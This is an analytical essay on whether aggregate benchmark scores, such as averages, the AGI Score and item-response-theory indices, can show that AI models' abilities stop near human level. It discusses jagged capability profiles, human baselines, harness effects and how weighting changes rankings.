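# Can aggregate benchmark scores show that an AI model's abilities stop near human level?

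## What a human-level ceiling would mean

Researchers measure AI models with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred science questions each marked right or wrong. Because there are now so many benchmarks, several organisations combine a model's results on many of them into one number, called an aggregate score, which readers compare with human scores. Whether an aggregate score near the human level shows that the model's abilities stop there depends on what "stop there" means, and on some assumptions about tests that people rarely state.

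A single human-level ceiling is hard to define because AI models can do better than specialists on one task and worse than ordinary adults on another. In 2026, OpenAI used its models to construct a proof of finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, an open problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of AI beyond human level, lists the proof among the year's results. In October, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about pictures and video clips, chosen so that any attentive adult should be able to answer them. Twenty people got 93.1% right, while the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. One question shows a library shelf and asks whether two more white books would fit on it. They would fit in the existing gaps,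 but GPT-6 Astra answered no on all three attempts, according to *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), an announcement from Elorian, one of the two companies behind the test.

That same model also has both high and low results. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

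Guo and colleagues did not test the models that came out in November, so their figure doesn't show whether the newest ones still fail. A Google DeepMind test of 24 November gives a partial answer. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 elementary prompts in families of four close variants and ran each prompt repeatedly. The top five models scored 100% when one success in the repeated tries was enough. When a model had to be right every time on every variant, the best one passed 92.4% of families. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra. The remaining failures on these tasks are therefore mostly a matter of unreliability, since the newest models can do nearly all the tasks but sometimes get them wrong. Across all 18 models tested, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.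 Kelly and colleagues kept only seed prompts that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so their exam leans towards known weak spots. Some weak spots are also shrinking fast. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, reports that the best model read 13.3% of analogue clocks correctly in September 2025 and 66.7% a year later, against 89.1% for people.

### Scores, profiles and two kinds of ceiling

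A capability profile lists a model's levels on separate abilities, while an aggregate score combines them. The research group Epoch AI publishes both. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an aggregate score of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a lower aggregate score, 164, but a higher software engineering score, 167, so anyone who saw only the aggregates would pick the wrong model for programming. On a rival index, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) similarly ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second overall but first on a test of scientific research workflows.

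A model's profile is uneven, or jagged, when its highs and lows lie far apart measured against people. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison with people part of the definition. It compares a model with groups of people rather than one person, because nobody is equally good at everything. A model that beat the group by the same margin at every task would count as perfectly smooth, so smoothness in this sense is separate from being at human level. The paper also reduces the spread to a single jaggedness index, much as the AGI Score reduces the levels to a single number.

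"Human level" also needs a definition. A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on a benchmark under stated conditions, and it depends heavily on the group chosen. Morris and colleagues name two obvious candidates, a representative sample of adults and a sample of experts. They recommend experts for skills with safety or economic consequences, such as programming where computer security is at stake. Even one group can yield two baselines. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), experts with doctorates scored 65% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, or 74% after discounting the mistakes they recognised themselves. A model that scored 70% would be above human level by the first figure but below it by the second.

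The word "ceiling" has two easily confused meanings. An ability ceiling is a level the model cannot exceed, while a test ceiling is the highest level a test can measure. ARC-AGI-3 has a test ceiling exactly at the human baseline. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, its official score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number taken by people playing the game for the first time, and 100% means matching or beating those people on every level. A model that needed a tenth of the actions would still score 100%. GPT-6 Astra's best score, 99.9%, could therefore mean that it is slightly better than the baseline players or enormously better, and only the separate action counts can help determine which. A benchmark is saturated when all the best models score near the maximum in this way.

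### Four claims that sound alike

People who say that AI will stop at human level, or has stopped there, may mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence.

The boldest claim is that the model's peak ability, meaning its highest level relative to people across all its abilities, tested or not, is roughly human. A single ability, fairly measured and far above a baseline fixed in advance, would refute this, and the evidence need not come from a benchmark. OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.7% on GPQA in December 2024, well above both expert figures, though a multiple-choice test is a poor way to measure how far above the experts a model is. A model's proof of something specialists had tried and failed to prove is stronger evidence. A defender of the claim might answer that the proof took a great deal of computing, so the fair comparison is with a large team of mathematicians with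 comparable resources. That baseline is legitimate, but anyone who switches to it has conceded that the model is above the individual expert.

The claim that a model's peak performance does not exceed human level is still weaker than the claim that it cannot exceed it, which is what an ability ceiling means. The ceiling claim also rules out performances nobody has yet seen. A result far above human level would refute both claims, while a long run of human-level results supports the first and leaves the second open.

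Another claim is that the model's overall level, across some combination of abilities, is about human. The natural way to refute this is to give people and the model the same tasks, combine both sets of results by the same rule, and find that the totals are far apart. But if one sensible weighting puts the model above people and another puts it below, there may be no fact about its overall level. This is likely when the model's abilities are very uneven, because the result then depends on how much weight is given to mathematics and how much to visual tasks such as looking at shelves. Even if the claim is true, the model's strongest abilities could be slightly or far above human level.

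A human-level ceiling could also mean that a model's weakest abilities hold whole tasks to human level or below. A job usually needs several abilities, and a brilliant analysis is of little use if the analyst has misread the chart. There is decent evidence for something like this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Margondai and colleagues cite an older test of AI research work that also supports this. The best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. A model would refute the claim if it performed well above human level on a whole task that draws on its weak ability, with no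 person doing part of the work. Tasks that don't draw on the weak ability can't test the claim. Proving a theorem, for example, does not require judging whether books fit on a shelf.

The last claim is that successive models stop improving near human level. Genewein and colleagues list this as an open question about the coming decade, along with the opposite possibility, that models keep improving until they outperform large human organisations. Refuting the claim would take a later model that clearly improves on an earlier one already past human level, on a test with room to show the improvement. Scores that level off at the top of a test's scale neither support the claim nor refute it. The ARC-AGI-3 scale, for example, ends at the human baseline, so scores will have to level off there even if models keep improving. So far there is no apparent slowdown as scores approach that level. On the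 semi-private set of games, the best verified score of a frontier model rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the set-up.

The four claims can be true or false in almost any combination. For example, a model could prove theorems no mathematician can prove, score about the same as people on average, and be unable to tidy a kitchen reliably, while its successors improve at all three. Its overall level would be human and a weak ability would limit its housework, but its best ability would be far above human level and there would be no plateau.

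### From a score to a ceiling

The inference that needs examining runs from "the aggregate is near human level" to the claim about peaks. It is an enthymeme, an argument with most of its premises left out. With the premises put back, it goes like this:

1. The tests cover the abilities that the claim is about.
2. The rule for combining results keeps the information about peaks.
3. People and models can be placed on one scale.
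4. The tests have room above human level.
5. The test conditions draw out the model's full ability.
6. The model's aggregate score is near human level.
7. Therefore, no ability of the model lies well above human level.

The argument needs all of its first five premises. If any one of them fails, a model that far exceeds people in some ability could still have the aggregate described in line 6. The tests might not cover that ability, averaging might hide it, or the human mark on the scale might not mean what it seems to. The test might also be too easy to measure the ability fully, or the test conditions might prevent the model from performing at its best.

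A set of benchmarks can leave out tasks that models do badly as well as tasks they do well. Guo and colleagues built their benchmark because existing visual tests concentrate on expert analysis or plain perception and so miss a large weakness. Morris and colleagues worry that a list of abilities drawn from human psychology may omit skills that models have and people do not. An aggregate score based on an incomplete list could be too high or too low, and how close it came to human level would depend partly on what the designers happened to include.

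The fifth premise matters because scores can depend heavily on elicitation, the prompts, tools, time and attempts that evaluators use to draw out what a model can do. An important part of elicitation is the harness, the software around a model that passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. Under the standard one, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, it scored 62.7% at the maximum reasoning setting and 38.6% at the medium setting. Under one that also preserves its internal reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9%, and the run cost less. Someone who had seen only the medium run would have put the model well below human level on a task where it matches people when its earlier reasoning is preserved.

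Zeng and colleagues found an even larger effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. It scored 95.35% with a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. The model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) were unchanged. The procedure slightly favored a higher score, because they reran any game with a score below 80, using a higher effort setting, and kept the better result. The reruns probably account for only a small part of the 82-point gain.

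This does not mean that every low score is the evaluator's fault. Guo and colleagues also raised the reasoning effort and gave models tools for manipulating the images, and the gap to people narrowed only modestly, so the weakness there seems to be mostly in the models. But a score of 50% does not show whether a model is at its limit or hampered by the test conditions. Evaluators can find out only by trying other conditions.

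### Where the idea of jaggedness comes from

The observation that a machine can be superhuman at a supposedly difficult task and helpless at a basic one is much older than language models. Morris and colleagues trace it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation while low-level perception took a great deal. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause. Perception errors accounted for 53%, failures to infer what the image implied but did not show for another 41%, and faulty reasoning from correct facts for 5%.

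In a 2023 study of AI and the productivity of knowledge workers, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote of a "jagged frontier". They found that the line between tasks AI could and could not take over did not follow how difficult people thought the tasks were. This partly explains why inferring a ceiling is so attractive. A person who cannot tell whether two books will fit on a shelf is unlikely to prove new theorems, so a few failures on easy tasks are fair evidence of that person's general limit. Judging models the same way is misleading.

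For safety planning, the main danger of assuming a human-level ceiling is being unprepared for a model's strongest abilities. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI system that found, checked and drafted patches for nearly a thousand Linux kernel flaws of a kind that lets an ordinary user take control of a machine. A security team that saw an aggregate score of "about human level" and prepared for attackers of about human skill and speed would have been unprepared for that, even if the score was accurate. A model's weak abilities hold back whole tasks, but they offer little protection against misuse because a person can supply the abilities the model lacks. This is one reason some safety plans assume there is no human ceiling. The opposite mistake, taking a model's strongest ability for its general level, leads people to hand over whole jobs that the model will do badly. Those failures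 tend to show up in use, whereas people may not notice an ability above their own until somebody uses it.

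## Averaging scores across uneven abilities

An aggregate score can set an upper bound on a model's strongest ability only if the rule for combining results keeps some information about that ability. The usual rule is the arithmetic mean. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), which applies voting theory to model rankings, describes the mean as the default for several prominent test suites, including GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU. It remains the default despite old complaints that a few extreme scores can dominate it and that it combines scores that may not be comparable.

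Suppose a suite tests ten abilities and scores each in standard deviations from the average of a human reference group. If human scores follow a bell curve, +3 is better than all but about one person in a thousand. A model that scores 0 on all ten abilities and a model that scores +3 on five and −3 on the other five both have a mean of 0. Both are therefore at human level on the aggregate score, although the second does better than nearly everyone on half of the abilities.

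The mean cannot separate these models because it is compensatory, meaning that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Raising a model's mean over 20 tests by 2 points takes 40 more points in total, whether they come from all 20 tests or from one. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* uses this property to study how many of a suite's datasets a developer would have to train on to take first place.

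### How high the strongest ability could be

A mean does give a lower limit. The highest of a set of numbers cannot be below their average, so a mean well above human level shows that at least one tested ability is well above it too. There is no matching upper limit unless one knows something more, such as how bad the weakest ability is. If there are n abilities and none scores below a level L, the highest reaches its maximum when all the others sit at L:

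highest ≤ n × mean − (n − 1) × L

If a model's scores on ten abilities average 0 and none is below −3, the highest could be +27, with the other nine at −3. Nobody could measure a score of +27 against any human population, but the figure shows how little a mean of 0 excludes. The limit rises as the suite grows, reaching +57 with 20 abilities. A broader suite is better in most respects, but its average constrains the highest score less.

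Knowing how spread out the scores are helps more. Let J be their standard deviation, the root of the average squared distance from the mean. An inequality that the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1968 then gives

highest ≤ mean + J × √(n − 1)

To prove this, let d be the distance from the mean to the highest score. The other n − 1 scores must together fall short of the mean by d, and the sum of their squared distances from the mean is smallest when each is d/(n − 1) below it. All n squared distances therefore add up to at least d² + d²/(n − 1) = d² × n/(n − 1). By definition they add up to n × J², so d can be at most J × √(n − 1).

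For the model with five scores of +3 and five of −3, J is 3 and the limit is +9, three times its actual best. A model can reach that limit, since one with −1 on nine abilities and +9 on the tenth also has a mean of 0 and a J of 3. A model with +1 on nine abilities and −9 on the tenth has the same mean and J, and its highest score, +1, is the lowest possible with those figures. So someone who knows both the mean and J can conclude only that the best of the ten scores is between +1 and +9.

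For an average to support a ceiling, the model's abilities would have to be very even. If the mean of ten abilities is 0, J would have to be a third of a standard deviation or less to guarantee that none of them exceeds +1. The guarantee would cover only those ten abilities.

### The jaggedness index

The J in Samuelson's inequality is also the jaggedness index that Morris and colleagues propose. They start from a z-score for each task, which is the model's score minus the human average, divided by the human standard deviation. Their example uses two tasks. On AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics competition, people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 13.2, so its z-score is (13.2 − 6.24)/3.5, or 1.99. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and Gemini got 41%, a z-score of −1.02. The table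 adds a row for an imaginary model with perfect scores on both tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Mean | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| Full marks on both tests | 2.50 | 1.57 | 2.04 | 0.47 |

Morris and colleagues put Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics in roughly the top 3% of human experts and its visual reasoning in the bottom 16% of people. Its mean score of 0.49, slightly above the average person, describes neither ability. Adding J to the mean gives each model's best score exactly (0.49 + 1.50 = 1.99 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.38 + 0.91 = 2.29 for Gemini 3 Pro). This always happens with two tasks, because two numbers are each one standard deviation from their mean. With n tasks, the best score can be up to J√(n − 1) above the mean, so if the same mean and J came from ten tasks, Gemini 2.5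 Pro's best score could be as high as 4.99.

J fell by about 0.6 between the two models, which Morris and colleagues interpret as Gemini becoming smoother, because its visual reasoning improved more than its mathematics. Its visual reasoning did improve more, but its mathematics score had little room to rise. Full marks on AIME is a z-score of 2.50, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could have gained at most 0.51 there, compared with 2.59 on the visual puzzles. A model with full marks on both tests would still have a J of 0.47, only because the tests have different maximum z-scores. A falling J may therefore mean that a model's weak abilities are catching up, or that its strong ones have reached the test's maximum score.

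The index also has its own maximum. Very large z-scores would dominate it, and the z-score could be infinite on a task that no person can do, so Morris and colleagues suggest clipping, which replaces any z-score above a limit C with C and any below −C with −C. Their example uses C = 3. Clipping doesn't change the Gemini scores, because neither test allows a z-score that high. For the model with nine abilities at −3 and one at +27, the +27 becomes +3, the mean drops from 0 to −2.4, and J drops from 9 to 1.8. A model at human level on average, with one extraordinary ability, now looks well below human level and only moderately uneven. Samuelson's inequality still holds for the clipped scores, but the upper bound it gives, −2.4 + 1.8 × 3 = 3, reflects the clipping limit rather than the model's ability.

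Morris and colleagues concede that the limit is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest tying it to a human percentile, such as the 99th (a z-score of 2.3) or the 99.9th (3.1), or measuring spread by the median absolute deviation, which extreme values hardly affect. Either would be a sensible way to summarize a model's usual level. But a percentile limit still restricts how much a very high score can count, and a statistic that resists outliers is poorly suited to showing whether a model has any.

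### Three averages for Atari

Researchers who trained programs to play Atari games ran into these problems years before anyone averaged language models' scores. They put each game on a human-normalised scale, where 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a professional games tester after about two hours' practice. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN, which learned 49 games from the screen image, scored 2,539% on Video Pinball and 0% on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to explore for a long time before earning any points. Video Pinball alone added 52 percentage points to the mean over the 49 games. Two scores that high would put the mean above 100% even if the program scored 0% on the other 47 games.

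Many researchers therefore reported the median, the score on the middle game. The median keeps a few games from dominating, but it ignores how high the better half of the scores goes and how low the worse half goes. On the later standard set of 57 games, a program could score zero on 28 and still have a superhuman median. A capped mean avoids this problem by counting each game as at most 100%, so a program reaches 100% only by matching the tester on every game.

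In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to outscore the human tester on all 57 Atari games in the benchmark. DeepMind's MuZero had a higher mean and median, but it fell below the tester on six games, and its capped mean, which counts any score above the tester's as 100%, was about 90%. Which program ranked higher therefore depended on the average used. Agent57's capped mean was exactly at human level (100%), although its abilities went far beyond that, with an ordinary mean of over 4,700%.

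Even those scores of thousands of per cent can mislead, because they depend on the human baseline. In 2019 Marin Toromanoff and colleagues compared Atari programs with human world records instead of the tester's scores. They argued that earlier claims of superhuman play might not be accurate, because a tester with two hours' practice plays far below the level of the best humans. An uncapped average can therefore exaggerate superhuman ability if the human baseline is low, although a capped average can hide it.

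### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt to express a language model's general level as a share of a person's, uses a similar cap. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its AGI Score gives 10% to each of ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used map of human cognitive abilities. Each domain's 10% is split among narrower abilities. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus carry 2% each.

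| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

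GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics. The OpenAI models that constructed the Navier–Stokes proof a year later could not have earned a point more, because the domain stops at what a well-educated adult can do. Any ability beyond that adds nothing to the total. This is deliberate, since Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure whether a system has the range of abilities that people have, and a cap prevents brilliance at mathematics from paying for a lack of memory. (Below the cap, the domains still compensate for one another.)

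So even a perfect score could not show that a model's abilities stop near human level. A model with 100% would have reached the adult mark in all ten domains, but it might have stopped there or gone far past it in every one. The total measures how much of the human range a model still lacks, so a lower total is no better as evidence of how far its strongest abilities reach. A score of 57% could come from 5.7 percentage points in each of the ten domains, or from the full 10 points in five domains, 7 in another and none in the remaining four. Hendrycks and colleagues describe current systems as narrower than well-educated people overall but far smarter on some specific tasks.

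They also warn that the total "could be misleading", because a sum can obscure a critical failure. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited its use. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile next to the total. The profile reveals weaknesses that the total hides, but it does much less to reveal hidden strengths, because its domain scores stop at the same cap.

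There is little evidence of how the strongest models of 2026 would score. The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave only the GPT-4 and GPT-5 results in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, still drew on the domain scores in the original table. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd guessed that GPT-5.4, now several generations old, would beat GPT-5's score in an agentic harness, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%. Others have since made much larger claims. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared after the release of GPT-6 Astra that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman said he thought "we're there", but neither named a definition or a test.

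### Averages that penalise weakness

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the AGI Score for letting strong domains compensate for weak ones at all. He replaces the arithmetic mean with a family of averages, the power means. For n domain scores s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 and 100, the power mean with exponent p is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p sets how much high scores can make up for low ones. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary mean. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0, taken as a limit, it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p goes towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. For a model with scores of 90 and 10, these four cases give 50, 30, 18 and 10.

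Fourati used an earlier set of GPT-5's domain scores, with a total of 58 instead of 57. GPT-5 scores 58 at p = 1, 50 at p = 0.5, 16 at p = 0, and 0 at p = −1. To get a single number, he averages the score over p from −1 to 1, which gives 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4.

The geometric mean of 16 depends on how zeros are handled. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, which would make the whole mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a floor of one millionth, which he describes as a kind of noise level. A floor a hundred times smaller would lower the 16 to 10. The floor also affects the area score of 24.

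Fourati's own simulation shows how strongly the geometric mean responds to the weakest domain. He imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 instead of 0 for memory storage and is otherwise identical. The arithmetic mean rises from 58 to 61, while the geometric mean rises from 16 to about 55.

GPT-5's abilities may seem more modest when its aggregate score is 24 instead of 58, but both figures summarise the same ten domain scores. The difference between them has no bearing on whether its abilities have a ceiling. The claim that every ability stops near human level is about the highest score. A power mean approaches the highest score as its exponent p goes towards plus infinity, but Fourati's range ends at 1. Even the right exponent would not help with these scores, because GPT-5's highest domain scores are 100, the maximum possible.

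Fourati argues that the area score is the better summary by comparing it with results on other tests. GPT-5's area score of 24 is closer than 58 to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which two versions of the model got about 18% and 10%. For GPT-4, he compares the area score of 7 with a result of about 6% on a difficult reasoning test. These matches are weak evidence, because a share of puzzles solved and an average over cognitive domains have no common unit, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have matched a different number.

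He also applies the method to 17 ordinary benchmarks. On his scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 against 56.5) but a lower harmonic mean (10.8 against 16.8). Two benchmarks account for most of this reversal. One tests reading computer screens, and GPT-5.1's score of 3.5%, against Claude's 36.2%, shows a real weakness. The other is a set of exceptionally hard competition problems, on which GPT-5.1 got 1.0% and Claude 1.6%, though 1% may be no worse than most people would do. Because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and the scores are not relative to human performance, a rule that penalises low scores partly penalises models because the tests are hard.

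### Whether weak abilities limit strong ones

The preference for such rules rests on an argument about how abilities work together. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest parts. Suppose a task has three stages and the model must get all of them right. If it succeeds 99% of the time at two stages and 20% of the time at the third, it completes the task about 20% of the time, and perfecting the two good stages would make almost no difference. If most worthwhile tasks were like this, a model's superhuman abilities would rarely show in its finished work.

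Morris and colleagues accept a version of this. They argue that complex harmful acts, such as planning a biological attack, seldom depend on one narrow skill, and that a model probably needs some minimum of memory or planning before even great strengths affect society much. A model with very uneven abilities may also depend on people to do what it can't, which would make it less likely to escape human control than an equally strong but more even one.

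The usual reply is that a model does not need an ability if something else can supply it. A model that cannot store new memories can keep notes in its context window, the text it can take in at once, or look things up in a database. In the three-stage example, a tool that succeeds 90% of the time at the weak stage would raise the success rate for the whole task from 20% to 88%. A striking example is GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect run on ARC-AGI-3, which used a harness that preserved its reasoning. That reasoning was the model's own, so *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) draws too sharp a contrast when it credits the software.

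Hendrycks and colleagues are skeptical of workarounds in general, which they call "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts use a lot of computation, can overload a model's attention, and will not work for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. A search tool can supply facts, but it does not learn from what happens. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, adds that abilities that depend on workarounds are brittle. If a model remembers a user's preferences only because they are in its context window, it forgets them when the window is cleared. He would therefore retest models after a delay, without the workarounds, and count only the abilities that persist.

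Reynolds's test is a good way to find out what a model has learned, but it is less suitable for finding out what the model can do. Nobody who uses a model for work has a reason to take away its context window, and few people would do well at their jobs without written notes. He partly allows for this by asking whether a support extends an ability or replaces a missing one. The objection about long tasks is harder to answer. A game in ARC-AGI-3 is much shorter than a project of several weeks, so success there does not show that notes and preserved reasoning are enough for the project. Hong found that no model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, and weak memory is only one possible cause.

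How much a weak ability matters therefore depends on the task and the tools available. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics despite having no long-term memory storage, although the engine comparison suggests that a weak part limits the whole machine.

### How weights change the order of models

Averaging also requires choosing weights, and even equal weighting is a choice. Reynolds argues that equal weighting counts different failures the same, even though a slow system can still learn and reason while one that retains nothing cannot build on experience. He suggests weighting each domain partly by how strongly it correlates with general intelligence in human test results, and partly by how much other abilities depend on it. His illustrative weights range from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed, with knowledge and mathematics at 13% each and memory storage at 7%.

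With these weights, the domain scores of Hendrycks and colleagues average to about 64% instead of 57% for GPT-5, and about 30% instead of 27% for GPT-4. This is odd, because the proposal starts from the complaint that equal weights overrate a system without memory. GPT-5's score rises because the human test data give the most weight to reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, where it is strong, and give memory storage less weight than equal weighting does. Reynolds presents the figures as a starting point and recommends also reporting the equal-weight score. But other weights could give GPT-5 any score from 0%, with all the weight on memory storage, to 100%, with all of it on mathematics.

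Changing the weights can also change which model comes first. *BenchScope* (2026) examines a ranking of 4,576 models by their average on six benchmarks. Two of these, BBH and MMLU-Pro, carry nearly the same information, so the average in effect counts it twice. Without MMLU-Pro, the leading model drops to fourth place and 1,477 models move by more than 100 places. When the weights vary at random, the leader changes 12% of the time if they stay close to equal, 19% of the time if they vary moderately, and 63% of the time if they vary widely. The leader under equal weights is first because it is good at everything the suite covers, but it ranks only 441st on MATH, the suite's mathematics benchmark.

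Rankings are not always this fragile. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on investment-banking work, tries several other weightings of its marking criteria, including equal weights and triple weight for each category in turn. No model moves by more than one place. One likely reason is that the criteria all concern the same kind of work, so a model that does well on some tends to do well on the rest. However, two rankings can be highly correlated and still have different models in first place. Kendall's τ, a measure on which 1 means identical order, is at least 0.944 in the banking test and 0.946 for the six-benchmark ranking without MMLU-Pro, but first place changes only in the six-benchmark ranking.

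Tests of how models behave towards people show the same sensitivity. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) scored ten models on whether they helped users and avoided harming them in simulated conversations. When every conversation counts equally, GPT-5.6 Luna ranks second at avoiding harm, with 66.3%. When each contributing benchmark counts equally, it scores 58.5% and ranks fourth, behind Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.6. GPT-5.6 Terra leads Luna by 0.2 points on helpful behaviour, but leaving out either of two benchmarks reverses their order. These scores measure conduct, not capability, but the arithmetic is the same. An average can also hide the fact that a model ranks first on one benchmark. GLM-5.2 ranks ninth of ten for helpful behaviour overall, but first on the benchmark for supporting users' creativity, where it passes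 90.6% of the checks.

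## Indices that infer one underlying ability

An average compares models fairly only if every model was scored on the same benchmarks, which is rarely the case. Evaluators drop benchmarks once they saturate, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have few scores in common. Some indices avoid this problem by using a statistical model to infer a single latent (unobserved) ability from the pattern of scores. The result looks more like a measurement of something real than an average does, so it also looks more like something that could have a ceiling.

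### Item response theory

The method behind these indices, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners want to compare students who sat different exams. A student with 70% on a hard exam may know more than a student with 90% on an easy one, and the marks alone cannot settle it. The theory therefore estimates the students' abilities and the difficulties of the questions (the "items") together. In a common version, each student has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty b and a slope a, and

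chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, often written σ. A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The slope determines how quickly that chance changes around that point. A question with a steep slope separates students just below its difficulty from those just above it, but hardly distinguishes two students who are both far above it.

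Nobody can observe θ, a or b directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the recorded answers. This works only if the exams have some students in common. If Anna took one exam, Ben took another and fifty other students took both, the results of those fifty show how much harder one exam is than the other, which puts Anna and Ben on the same scale.

The formula gives each student only one ability. If two students have the same θ, it predicts the same results for both, even if one is good at algebra and the other at geometry.

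### The Rosetta Stone model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the formula to AI models, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The slope reflects how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, models go from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything over a short range of capability.

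Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents a live index built on this model, lists GPT-5's capability as 150 on the index's current scale. It lists the ARC-AGI visual puzzles with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. Capability exceeds difficulty by 4.6, and 0.21 × 4.6 is about 0.97. Since e^(−0.97) is about 0.38, the predicted score is 1/1.38, or 72%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so GPT-5's predicted score there is 59%. Raising a model's predicted score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

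Ho and colleagues fitted the model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. They left out any AI model with three scores or fewer, because it would do little to link the benchmarks together. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing, but the method uses only the scores that exist. The fit starts with all capabilities and difficulties at 0 and all slopes at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large values keeps the estimates from growing without limit.

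The scores cannot determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. In the worked example, subtracting 100 from both capability and difficulty leaves the gap at 4.6. Halving all the capabilities and difficulties while doubling the slopes also leaves every prediction the same. Ho and colleagues therefore set both by convention, giving WinoGrande, a 2019 benchmark of commonsense sentence puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, is at 2.65. Choosing a different benchmark as the anchor makes little difference to the relative positions.

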